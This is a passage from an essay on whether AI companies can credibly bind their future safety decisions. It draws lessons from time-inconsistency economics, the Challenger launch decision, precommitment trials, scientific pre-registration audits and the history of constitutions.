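This supports step 3 better than the snack experiment does, because the students benefited from reading the evidence before they had a side. A developer could imitate this by deciding, before it runs its tests, which results would count as dangerous. Holden Karnofsky reported pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that risks were low, which is what one would expect when people interpret ambiguous results about their own product.

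### What other people expect

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that an unbiased, well-informed and well-intentioned decision-maker can still do better by following a rule. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but would build dams to protect any houses that were there. People know this, so they build on the flood plain, and the government then pays for the dams. The government has done what was best in the circumstances at each point, but if it had ruled out the dams beforehand, and people had believed it, nobody would have built there.

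Their main example concerned inflation. In a simplified form of their model, unemployment *u* depends on how far actual inflation *x* differs from the inflation people expected, *x*ᵉ:

*u* = *u*\* + λ(*x*ᵉ − *x*)

Here *u*\* is the normal rate of unemployment and λ is a positive number, say 0.5. If people expect no inflation and the government produces 4%, unemployment falls by two percentage points. Any government that cares about unemployment is tempted to do this, and people learn to expect it. Once they expect 4% and get 4%, unemployment returns to its normal rate and the country still has the inflation. Kydland and Prescott emphasized that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for this to happen, since choosing the best action at every moment is enough to cause it.

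If everyone expects an AI company to release its next model on schedule, whether or not its security is ready, their preparations make a delay harder. Customers build products that depend on the model, investors count on the revenue, and managers move security engineers to other work. By the time the company has to decide, stopping would hurt it far more than if people had expected a delay. They would have chosen differently if they had believed a promise to wait. Karnofsky's claim that safety policies push companies into work they would otherwise postpone also depends on people believing the policy, since engineers have little reason to hurry for a deadline they expect management to waive.

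Thomas Schelling had applied the same idea to conflict in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that people can gain power over others by giving up some of their freedom, provided the others can see that they have done so. An army that burns the bridge behind it shows the enemy that it will not retreat. He also observed that companies benefit from the legal "right" to be sued, because nobody would rely on their promises without it.

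Whether an AI company can influence a competitor by promising to hold back a risky model depends on what the competitor would gain by launching alone. Suppose two companies each have such a model. If both hold back, each gets 4, and if both launch, each gets 2. If only one launches, the one that holds back gets 0. If launching alone is worth 3, a company that is sure its rival will hold back does better by holding back too, so a believable promise from either one is enough to stop both. If launching alone is worth 5, a company that believes its rival's promise does better by launching, because it gets 5 instead of 4.

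A conditional promise works better in that second situation. If one company promises to hold back only as long as its rival does, the rival gets 4 by holding back and 2 by launching, so it holds back. For this to work, the company that made the promise must be able to see what its rival is doing. It must also be unable to break the promise, because it too could get 5 by launching alone. Schelling's theory therefore doesn't support unilateral commitments in general. They help if the other company mainly fears being left behind, but can backfire if it mainly wants to win.

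### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing the seven people on board. Engineers had argued for a delay the evening before, but their managers overruled them. How that happened is unusually well documented, mostly through the investigation by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers.

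A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. Since 1982, NASA had classed these seals as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In January 1985, a flight whose O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) came back with jet-black grease between the seals, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. That July, after worse damage elsewhere on a booster, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch told investigators they hadn't known about the constraint or the waivers.

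On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They prepared charts in a few hours and presented them on a conference call at about 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, explained that cold rubber would close the gap more slowly. The engineers recommended not launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which the shuttle had flown. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked past the seals on a flight at 75°F.

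George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch criterion for the temperature of the joints. He argued that Thiokol was proposing to invent one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the shuttle might not fly until April under such a limit.

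Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through their evidence again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said a management decision was necessary and asked Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers. Thiokol told NASA at about 11 p.m. that the data were inconclusive and recommended launching.

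Lund later explained to the Commission what had gone wrong. Thiokol was used to having to prove to NASA that its rockets were ready, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not prove this, and nobody else could have either. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, remarked to Boisjoly that a proof that the seals would fail would have been wrong about five of the joints, because only one failed.

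Mason and Lund both remembered the managers' discussion as calm and rational. If they were right, Challenger is poor evidence for the hot-cold gap and better evidence for motivated reasoning. The managers accepted a question that the engineers could not settle in their own favour with the available data.

A written temperature limit would probably have prevented the launch. J. A. Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about the engineers' figure, and that he would have expected the launch criteria to include it. Thiokol had the evidence by January 1985, a year before the accident, so there was time to write the limit down. Because nobody wrote it down, Mulloy could treat the engineers' number as a last-minute invention, and Boisjoly had no agreed document to point to. On the morning of the launch, an inspection team measured about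 8°F (−13°C) near the base of the right-hand booster, where the joint later failed. The team didn't report it, because no launch criterion covered surface temperatures.

That last detail also shows a danger of written rules, which is that people may stop thinking about whatever the rules leave out. Every contractor had certified its parts in writing, and the Commission found that NASA had followed the steps of its prelaunch review. Yet the documents for this flight did not mention the O-rings, and the Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the telephone conference.

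The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger case as an example of organisational misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how this explanation failed in the thirteenth month, when she examined three of the most controversial rule violations in the Commission's report and found that each action had complied with NASA's own rules. After working through a very large archive of NASA documents and interviews, she concluded that the accident came from mistake rather than misconduct. She called the underlying process the normalization of deviance. Engineers would find damage to a seal, study it and judge it acceptable, and the shuttle would fly and return. The next time, they compared the damage with what they had last accepted rather than with the original design. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that engineers used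 a heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, and these repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

Vaughan and the Commission disagree about blame. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". Vaughan's account is more troubling for anyone who trusts calm decisions, because in it NASA lowered its standards mostly in routine reviews over years, with time to think. A rule written in 1977 could have helped only if it had fixed the acceptable damage at the original standard and made each exception visible to people outside the booster project. The actual rules included a procedure for granting waivers.

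One case, chosen because it ended in disaster, cannot show how often engineers object to launches that would have gone well. But it does suggest that a rule made in advance should settle who has to prove what. Anthropic's version 2.2 and OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts both put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Under such a rule, Mulloy would have needed evidence that the seals worked in the cold, and Boisjoly would not have had to quantify the danger.

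### Trials with savers and smokers

Economists have tested precommitment by offering it to randomly chosen people. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer a new savings account to 710 people, chosen at random from 1,777 current or former customers they had surveyed. The account locked money away until the customer reached a date or savings target they had set. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account, so a customer with perfect self-control had no reason to want it. Even so, 202 people, or 28%, opened one. After a year, average savings in the group assigned to receive the offer, including people who didn't open the account, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group.

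Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tried something harsher in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). They offered smokers in the Philippines an account in which to deposit money for six months. Smokers who then passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back. Otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% of those offered the account signed up. Smokers who were offered it, whether or not they signed up, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests after a year. If the offer helped only the people who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by roughly 3 ÷ 0.11, or 27 percentage points.

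Precommitment can evidently change the behaviour of people who choose it, sometimes by a lot. Most people did not choose it, even to quit smoking, which many smokers say they want to do. If companies behave similarly, voluntary safety policies will attract developers that already distrust their own future judgement and leave out others that may need the restraint more. The Seoul signatories without a policy fit this pattern, though they may have had other reasons for not having one.

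These results are harder to apply to AI developers because a bank enforced the commitments. It held the savers' money and could refuse to return it early. A laboratory test decided whether a smoker had succeeded, and the smoker could not change the contract partway through. An AI developer usually writes its own policy, runs the tests, holds any money at stake and can amend the terms. Keeping a commitment may also give the developer's competitors an advantage, a problem that a smoker who quits does not face. The trials are therefore good evidence for commitments that someone else enforces, but provide little evidence about a policy that a company can change on its own.

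### How calm does a decision need to be?

Critics of early commitments object that people also know least during calm periods. Strotz thought uncertainty was the main reason people don't bind themselves more often, because they will give something up to keep their options open. Economists have since modelled this as a trade-off between commitment and flexibility. Kydland and Prescott wanted governments to adopt simple rules and suggested that changes take effect only after two years. A two-year delay would suit AI companies badly. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy after nine months. Under such a delay, the new text would not apply until February 2028, when it would describe models several generations old.

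The objection is strongest against detailed rules. In 1985 Thiokol did not know at what temperature an O-ring would fail, but it knew the coldest temperature at which one had worked. It could have written a rule against launching at lower temperatures until someone produced better data. An AI developer can likewise decide who must approve an exception, who must see it and which side bears the burden of proof long before it knows what its next model can do. But it cannot know that early which filters will stop an attacker who uses that model.

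Promises are also easier to make when they don't have to be kept soon. Strotz noticed that people who resolve to save more usually plan to begin next month, and that the US Army attracted volunteers by letting them start with a furlough. The present bias that makes a launch tempting on the day also makes it easy to promise, two years ahead, to give it up. A calm period may therefore produce many sincere promises that nobody keeps. Anthropic's plan to define its ASL-4 safeguards later may have been one of them. Outsiders can learn more from what a company gives up immediately. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security work to take staff time, which a company with no intention of keeping its policy would have been reluctant to commit.

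Finally, a company in a race may never have a calm period. By the time it has released one model it is training the next, and competitors may be close behind. Anthropic revised its policy so often in 2026 that it is hard to find a quiet month. Defenders of deciding in advance can reply that calm is a matter of degree. Countries often write constitutions during a crisis, and some of these last.

The bargaining experiment suggests that asking whether the people writing a rule already know whom it will hurt is a more practical test than asking whether they are calm. A developer with disappointing results for a model it hopes to sell next week is poorly placed to decide what counts as dangerous. It can do better by setting the standard before it trains the model, even in a busy month. Even then, the developer knows that it will be the one wanting to release the model, whereas the students who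 read the file first could have ended up on either side of the lawsuit. An outside expert who reviews the draft rule and has nothing to sell is closer to the students' position.

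## What does pre-registration in science show about deciding in advance?

Like the students who read the motorcyclist's file after learning which side they were on, scientists have a stake in what their evidence shows, because a positive result is easier to publish. Since 2000, many scientists have published their plan for a study before seeing its results, a practice called pre-registration. Other researchers have compared thousands of these plans with the papers that followed, so there is unusually good evidence about whether people keep to decisions they made in advance.

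### The trouble with choosing afterwards

Suppose that researchers test a heart drug that does nothing, and record 20 outcomes, such as strokes, blood pressure and deaths. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong no more than 5% of the time. If the 20 outcomes are independent of one another, the probability that at least one of them looks significant by luck is

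1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

So the researchers have about a 64% chance of finding an effect to report even though the drug is useless. If they had named one outcome beforehand and judged the drug by that alone, the chance would have been 5%. In a real trial the outcomes are related, since people with high blood pressure also have more strokes, so the chance would usually be between 5% and 64%.

This can happen without anyone cheating. A trial that measures five outcomes at two dates, and can include or exclude patients who missed doses, already allows 20 possible analyses. A researcher who looks at the data before choosing may run only one of them and sincerely believe it was the obvious choice.

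### What a registered plan does

The plan for a drug trial specifies the main outcome, such as deaths within three years, as well as how many patients the researchers will recruit, whom they will exclude and which statistical test they will use. The researchers file the plan in a public registry, which records the date and keeps earlier versions. When their paper comes out, readers can check whether its main outcome matches the one in the plan. Two large registries, ClinicalTrials.gov and ISRCTN, opened in 2000. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring researchers to register a trial before it starts as a condition of publication, according to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023).

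A pre-registered plan limits what researchers can claim much more than what they can do. Under CONSORT, reporting guidelines that hundreds of medical journals endorse, researchers can replace an outcome they planned to measure after the trial has begun if their paper declares the change and gives the reason.

In a registered report, the journal's reviewers criticise the plan before the researchers collect any data, and the journal then agrees to publish the paper whatever the results. In 2013, *Cortex* became the first journal to accept such reports, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, although a parapsychology journal had run a similar scheme from 1976 to 1992.

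### Fewer positive results

If researchers had been choosing their outcomes after the fact, positive results should have become rarer once they had to register their trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked for this in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered before publication, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all of which had been registered before publication, only 2 (8%) did.

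Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If neither of the two successful trials was among those twelve, 14 of the 25 teams could have announced a success had they been free to pick their outcome. That would be 56%, almost exactly the rate before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop, because other changes around 2000 could also explain it. Ordinary heart care had improved, so new treatments could add less benefit. The institute had also become directly involved in most of its trials, whereas outside investigators had started most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin found less support for the idea that the later trials compared drugs with tougher alternatives, since about the same share of trials in both periods used a placebo for comparison.

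Another reason for doubt is that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many probably began before they could have put a plan there. They may still have registered before anyone saw the results, but Kaplan and Irvin recorded only whether they registered before publication. Disappointing results are also normal in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 of them across medicine, and only 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

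The contrast is even larger in psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers with the first in each of 71 registered reports. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

A success rate of 96% is hard to believe. Researchers commonly design a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so even if every hypothesis in a field were true, about one study in five should fail. But selective publication alone could have produced this rate, even if no researcher chose an analysis after seeing the data. Suppose psychologists run 100 studies and 44 give positive results. If all 44 are published, along with only 2 of the other 56, then 44 of the 46 published papers, or 96%, are positive. In that case most of the benefit of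 registered reports would come from the journal's promise to publish whatever the result. Some of the gap between registered reports and other papers may also come from the choice of topics, since a researcher who doubts a famous finding has a good reason to test it in a format that guarantees publication even if the effect doesn't appear.

Pre-registration seems to do much less when nobody reviews the plan. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 psychology studies that had earned a badge or prize for pre-registration with 193 related studies that had no plan. They expected fewer positive results in the pre-registered group but didn't find them. In *The Uptake of Preregistration*, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) found that 45% of pre-registered sports science studies fully supported their hypotheses, compared with 56% of the others, a difference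 they considered too small to matter in practice.

Parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic powers, is a useful test of pre-registration because most scientists think there is nothing to find. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, examined a registry at the University of Edinburgh. Its administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study and have asked for revisions to almost every submission. Once testing starts, the researcher can't alter or withdraw the plan. The results supported 16 of 100 hypotheses registered there, compared with 95 of 204 (47%) in studies published without a plan in the same journals.

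Wiseman and Watt conclude that registries reduce false findings only when someone scrutinises the plans. This fits the psychology results, but no one assigned studies to the registry at random, and more careful researchers may have been more willing to use it. Watt also helped found the registry. If psychic powers don't exist, sound tests at the 5% level should support about 5% of hypotheses that they do, so even the reviewed studies found support about three times as often as expected. A plan can't correct flaws in how a study is run, such as a badly shuffled deck of cards or an experimenter who unintentionally gives the answer away.

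### How often researchers break their plans

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with the plans written before each trial began. They were looking for outcome switching, in which researchers drop, add or re-rank outcomes without telling the reader. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes that the researchers had not declared as new, an average of more than five per trial.

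The team found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials and sent the journals a correction letter about each. The journals published 23 of the letters. *The Lancet* printed most of those it received, after an average delay of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all the letters they received.

All five journals were listed as endorsing the CONSORT guidelines, yet several editors defended practices that the guidelines forbid. Editors at the *New England Journal* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, though both had published papers that reported unplanned ones. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that specifying outcomes in advance was "not an altar at which to worship", and complained that Goldacre's team treated any later change as bad science. The team had counted a change as correct whenever the paper declared it.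 The *New England Journal* said, in effect, that interested readers could compare planned and reported outcomes themselves, which took Goldacre's experienced team between one and seven hours per trial.

When psychologists began to pre-register their studies, they often departed from their plans without fully disclosing it. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, collected the first 38 plans behind papers that earned a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They couldn't check 11 of them, because the final plan was hard to identify or left out basic details such as the sample size. Of the other 27 studies, two followed their plan completely and one disclosed every change. The remaining 24 made at least one change without fully disclosing it, most often in the statistical analysis or in the rules for excluding participants.

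Newer audits show little sign that the problem has gone away, though each counts something slightly different. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found a major mismatch in the main outcome in 76 of 285 trials in gastroenterology and liver disease. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (2024) found that the main outcomes in 124 of 466 publications did not match the registered ones at all, and only four publications gave specific reasons for a mismatch. Bennett and colleagues checked 134 pre-registered sports science papers with a hypothesis against their plans, and in 93 the hypothesis was missing from the plan or different. The Transmitter reports a similar audit by the psychologist Peter Clayson and his team, which found that only 15 of 92 published brain-recording studies had followed their plans in full.

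These figures include both trivial and serious departures. One team in the psychology sample had planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake and said so. Clayson thinks that busy researchers don't bother to report small changes they expect to be harmless. But some switching is harmful. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review of 27 audits, eight of which examined how switching affected the results. In half the trials, it favoured significant findings.

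Few people notice when a paper departs from its pre-registered plan, because few read the plan. *Some Data Indicating that Editors and Reviewers Do Not Check Preregistrations* covers 201 pre-registered articles from the PLOS journals, which publish their reviewers' reports. In 14% of cases a reviewer or editor showed some sign of having opened the plan, and in 10% someone commented on how it compared with the paper. Some reviewers may have looked without mentioning it, but probably too few to change the overall result.

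In *Peer reviewed evaluation of registered end points* (2022), thirteen medical journals tried to reduce discrepancies between papers and their registrations by sending reviewers the registered outcomes along with the manuscript. This made no detectable difference. *Discrepancy review* tested a more direct approach, adding a reviewer whose only task was to compare the paper with its plan. Authors dealt with most of these reviewers' comments. This was only a feasibility study, so we can't infer from it how much the papers improved, but making someone responsible for the comparison looks more promising than just making the comparison easier.

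### Can a plan rescue a weak theory?

Some psychologists think pre-registration addresses the wrong problem. In 2019 Aba Szollosi and six colleagues circulated a paper titled "Preregistration is redundant, at best". They argued that a statistical test is informative only if its statistical model matches the theory the researcher wants to test, and that writing the test down early does nothing to improve the match.

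Donkin and Szollosi, in *Unpacking the Disagreement*, illustrate this with a correlation between two columns in an unlabeled data set. The correlation may be strong, but without a theory of what the columns measure, nobody can say where else it should appear. They also argue that an explanation is no worse for coming after the data. If the explanation has further implications, researchers can check those against other observations, including ones they already have.

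Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a psychologist who favours pre-registration, replied that it was never meant as a complete solution. It keeps researchers from unknowingly biasing their results towards the hypothesis they prefer, and he thought a serious criticism would have to offer another way to do that. *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019) defends it as harm reduction, a public health term for limiting the damage from a problem one can't yet remove.

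Wagenmakers is right about the arithmetic. In the heart drug example, naming one outcome beforehand cuts the risk of a false alarm from 64% to 5%, whether or not the researchers understand the heart. But it doesn't show whether they chose the right outcome, and on this point the critics have the stronger argument. An AI company could decide years ahead what score on a biology exam marks a model as dangerous, and keep to that threshold perfectly. If the hard part of making a weapon is the laboratory work, the company would have committed to a test that misses the danger.

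### What carries over to AI thresholds

Like a registered plan, a dated safety policy lets outsiders see when someone has changed a standard set in advance. Anthropic's change log makes this fairly easy. But a medical registry belongs to a third party and preserves what the researcher first wrote. AI companies mostly publish policies on their own websites, where they control which old versions remain, so outsiders have good reason to keep copies.

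The medical journals' record suggests that publishing a plan won't by itself make anyone compare it with what was done. The comparison is also harder for AI. Goldacre's team could work from public documents, because a reader can check the results in a trial's paper against the plan. Anthropic kept its detailed list of worrying abilities private, for understandable reasons, and a reader would need access to the tests, not just the policy, to tell whether the company applied the standard it had set.

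When checkers have access, the order of events is one of the most useful things they can establish. If a company tests its new model in March and raises a threshold in June, readers have reason to suspect that the result influenced the rule, whereas they could judge a threshold raised before the test on its merits. Readers can't tell which came first unless the company dates its tests as well as its threshold changes. CONSORT's approach to changes would also suit AI policies, because it lets people correct a bad plan as long as they disclose the change.

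Pre-registration also differs from a safety policy in how much the writers know in advance. A trial's plan covers one experiment, and the researchers know the drug, the patients and the length of the study when they write it, whereas a safety policy has to cover models that nobody has built and that may have abilities nobody has thought of. Scientists depart from their plans even in the easier case, often for good reasons, so a company should expect to revise its policy more often than a trial team revises its protocol.

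A negative result also usually harms a scientist much less than a halt would harm an AI company. The scientist has a duller paper to publish, and with a registered report the journal has already agreed to publish it. The company might lose a year's revenue and its place in the market. Since researchers so often change their plans quietly with little at stake, there is no reason to expect better of a company with a great deal at stake. Drug companies are in a position closer to the AI company's, and they sponsored or supplied drugs for 23 of the 25 later heart trials, 21 of which had null results. But a public institute funded those trials and was directly involved in running most of them.

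Pre-registration also requires less of people than an if-then safety commitment does. A researcher who honestly reports a disappointing result has done everything the plan required, but an AI company that honestly reports a dangerous model has only shown that the commitment's condition is met, and still has to hold the model back.

Pre-registration fits AI best when a company is about to test one finished model. Suppose the company plans a laboratory trial that compares beginners who have the model's help with beginners who have only the internet. Before the trial starts, it could register that it will treat the model as having crossed the threshold if the model's help raises the success rate by at least five percentage points, or if the trial is too imprecise to rule out a rise of that size. The company would then have decided in advance how to treat an inconclusive result. As in a registered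 report, outside experts could review the plan and object if the task is too easy or the sample too small.

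## What do constitutions and budget rules show about binding later decisions?

Unlike a registered plan, which limits what scientists can claim, a safety policy has to limit what a company does. Constitutions also have to limit actions, and this is harder for them because the governments they restrict control the police, the army and the budget. Countries have written enough constitutions since the 1780s for researchers to compare the ones that worked with the ones that didn't.

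### How a constitution binds

A constitution is usually harder to change than an ordinary law. In the United States, two thirds of each house of Congress must normally propose an amendment, and three quarters of the states must then ratify it. *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (Elster, 1995) lists stricter amendment rules among the usual marks of a constitution, although New Zealand's parliament can change the country's constitution by ordinary legislation. Many countries also give a separate body, usually a court, the last word on what the text means, so that a government can't justify its actions with its own interpretation. Some countries also require a delay. Sweden's parliament has to pass an amendment twice, with a general election in between, which gives voters a chance to remove the people who proposed it.

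All this makes a constitution hard to change lawfully, but it doesn't explain why a government would obey one. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), James Madison asked whether it was enough to mark the limits of each branch precisely and "trust to these parchment barriers", and he thought experience had already shown that it wasn't.

Virginia's constitution expressly separated the legislature, the executive and the courts. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, reported that the legislature nevertheless decided cases that belonged to the courts and habitually directed the executive. Judges and officials depended on the legislature for their pay, and some for their jobs, so they were unlikely to object. Pennsylvania had gone further and set up a council of censors to check whether anyone had violated its constitution. The council met in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had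 passed many laws without first printing them for the public, violated the right to trial by jury, and changed judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed. Both sides of the council agreed on most of the facts. The council could censure officials, order impeachments and call a convention to amend the constitution, but it could not strike down laws, only recommend that the legislature repeal them.

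In *The Federalist 51*, Madison argued that each branch needs both the power to resist the others and a personal reason to do so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing or paying the members of the others, because a judge whose salary depends on the legislature is independent in name only. The same would be true of a safety officer whom the chief executive can dismiss.

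Madison had also seen what happens when an agreement depends on goodwill. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, Congress asked the states for money but could not make them pay. If a state's contribution of 100 bought defence worth 300, spread equally over thirteen states, the country would gain 200, but the state that paid would get back only about 23. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) describes how states shirked for reasons of this kind. Congress tried to fix the problem with a 5% tax on imports, but this required an amendment that every state had to approve, and Rhode Island blocked it. The reformers eventually abandoned the Articles. States had been able to disobey them even though they were almost impossible to amend, so making a text rigid evidently does little good if nobody can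 enforce it.

### When people resist together

Rival branches don't fully solve the problem either, since a ruler with an army could ignore all of them. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the Stanford political scientist Barry Weingast treats policing a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens, who can defeat him together but not separately.

Some invented numbers show how this works. A ruler governs farmers and merchants, and each group has property worth 8. He can seize 3 from each. Resisting costs a group 1. If both groups resist, the ruler falls and each is left with 7. If only one resists, it loses and is left with 4. A group that submits while the ruler stays in power has 5. If the farmers think the merchants will resist with probability *p*, resisting is worth

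7*p* + 4(1 − *p*)

to them, which is more than 5 only if *p* is above one third. So the farmers may submit to a ruler they could easily help to overthrow, simply because they doubt that the merchants will join them.

The ruler can exploit this doubt. If people disagree about whether a new tax is an abuse, each group will wait for the other to act. He can also seize property from the farmers alone. The merchants then save 1 by staying out of the fight, although they will lose 3 later if the farmers stay out when he seizes the merchants' property.

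A constitution can help by raising *p*. If it forbids taxes without parliament's consent, and everyone knows that everyone else knows this, then an unauthorised tax gives both groups the same signal at the same moment. Each has more reason to expect the other to resist. The ruler can foresee this, so he doesn't impose the tax. Economists call a constitution self-enforcing when officials obey it out of their own interest, with no higher authority to force them.

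Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, summarise what such a constitution needs. Its limits must be public and reasonably clear, it must leave the ruler better off obeying than fighting, and it must serve every group whose help a successful rebellion would need. They test these conditions on Magna Carta, the charter of liberties that King John's barons forced on him in 1215. John disregarded it within 90 days and England returned to civil war, but later kings reissued the charter, and the 1225 version lasted.

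The original Magna Carta let a committee of 25 barons seize the king's castles if he broke his word, and the reissues dropped this clause. Leeson and Suarez argue that a ruler will risk a war if obeying a charter would leave him a ruler only in name, so the weaker reissues may have bound kings better than the original. They also mention a charter of 1201 in which King John confirmed the rights of England's Jews, including the right to live and travel in the kingdom. Edward I expelled the Jews in 1290. The charter protected a small minority, and nobody powerful had a reason to fight for it.

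A safety policy struggles to meet the requirement of clarity. People can readily tell when a government breaks a rule against unauthorised taxes, but not when a company breaks a rule against models that "significantly help" beginners make weapons, at least while test results are inconclusive. Employees, customers and officials may each suspect that a company has broken its own policy and still wait for someone else to say so.

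### England after 1688

The most famous application of this theory is to England's Glorious Revolution. James II, a Catholic king, ignored laws he disliked and dismissed judges who opposed him. On Weingast's account, the Crown could move against the Whigs, one of the two main parties, as long as the Tories went along with it. James then alienated the Tories too, and the two parties joined to replace him. The Bill of Rights of 1689 gave later politicians an agreed list of things that no monarch could do again, such as levying taxes or keeping a peacetime army without Parliament's consent.

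Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that the English Crown gained by losing the power to default, because people would then lend it far more. Earlier kings had forced people to lend to them and had sometimes failed to repay, so few people lent willingly. After 1688 the government needed Parliament's agreement for taxes, and Parliament contained many people with money to lend. As evidence, North and Weingast cited the rise in government debt from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the fall in the interest rate on new long-term loans from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s.

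Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh challenged this reading in 2006. They found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the revolution and moved with wars and with rates in Holland. Britain also did not borrow more cheaply than some European states whose rulers faced weaker limits. If the constitutional change had reassured lenders by itself, rates should have fallen sooner. The political scientist David Stasavage argued that lenders trusted the government more when the Whigs were in power, because many lenders belonged to that party or had influence in it. In his account, the government's commitment depended on who held office as well as on what Parliament had written down.

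*The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* points out that constitutional rules often have no effect on the rule of law, which is a problem for the theory that their main job is to coordinate citizens. It proposes that the people who constrain a ruler are often the administrators he needs to carry out his policies. A king can't collect a tax if the tax collectors refuse. This explanation may fit an AI company better than one based on a general uprising, since a company can't train or release a model without its engineers.

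### Which written rights change anything?

Studies of many countries offer more systematic evidence, much of it unfavorable to written promises. In *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, the law professors Chilton and Versteeg report that constitutional bans on torture and constitutional rights to free speech, free movement, education and healthcare are not associated with better outcomes. They do find better outcomes associated with freedom of religion and the rights to form unions and political parties.

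*Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2016) had already suggested that some rights seem to work because they create organisations with both the means and an incentive to defend them. A union facing a strike ban has members, money and lawyers, and it will cease to matter if it loses. When a government arrests a blogger, millions of people lose a little of their freedom of speech, but none has much reason to spend a year fighting the arrest in court.

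These are correlations, and a country whose unions are already strong may be more likely both to write union rights into its constitution and to respect them anyway. But the explanation matches Madison's, in which the holder of an office defends its powers because they are also his own, and the fate of the Jewish charter. The explanation is discouraging for AI, because a safety policy protects the general public. Each person has a small stake in the policy and most have never heard of it, so its promise resembles the right to free speech more than the right to form a union. A watchdog can take up the public's cause, as the Midas Project has, but it doesn't lose members or income when a company weakens a safeguard.

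Constitutions also don't last long. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that only half last more than nineteen years. If the risk were the same every year, a constitution would have about a 3.6% chance of ending in any given year. According to *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, an earlier paper from the same project, France, which has changed its constitution often, is more typical than the United States.

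According to *Book Review* (2009), a blog post about the study, constitutions seem to last longer if many groups took part in writing them, if they are detailed, and if they are easy to amend or reinterpret. People who can't adjust a text have a stronger motive to replace it, as the Americans did in 1787. The finding about amendment gives some support to companies that revise their safety policies often. However, Elkins and colleagues measured how long constitutions survived, not whether governments obeyed them. A dictator may leave an old constitution in force for decades because it has never stopped him from doing anything, and a company could amend its policy until it has no effect, without repealing it.

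### Written in a crisis, to bind somebody else

People who favour deciding in advance often say that a constitution lets a calm nation protect itself from its later passions, as Ulysses did with the Sirens. Elster helped popularise this comparison but later doubted it for two reasons.

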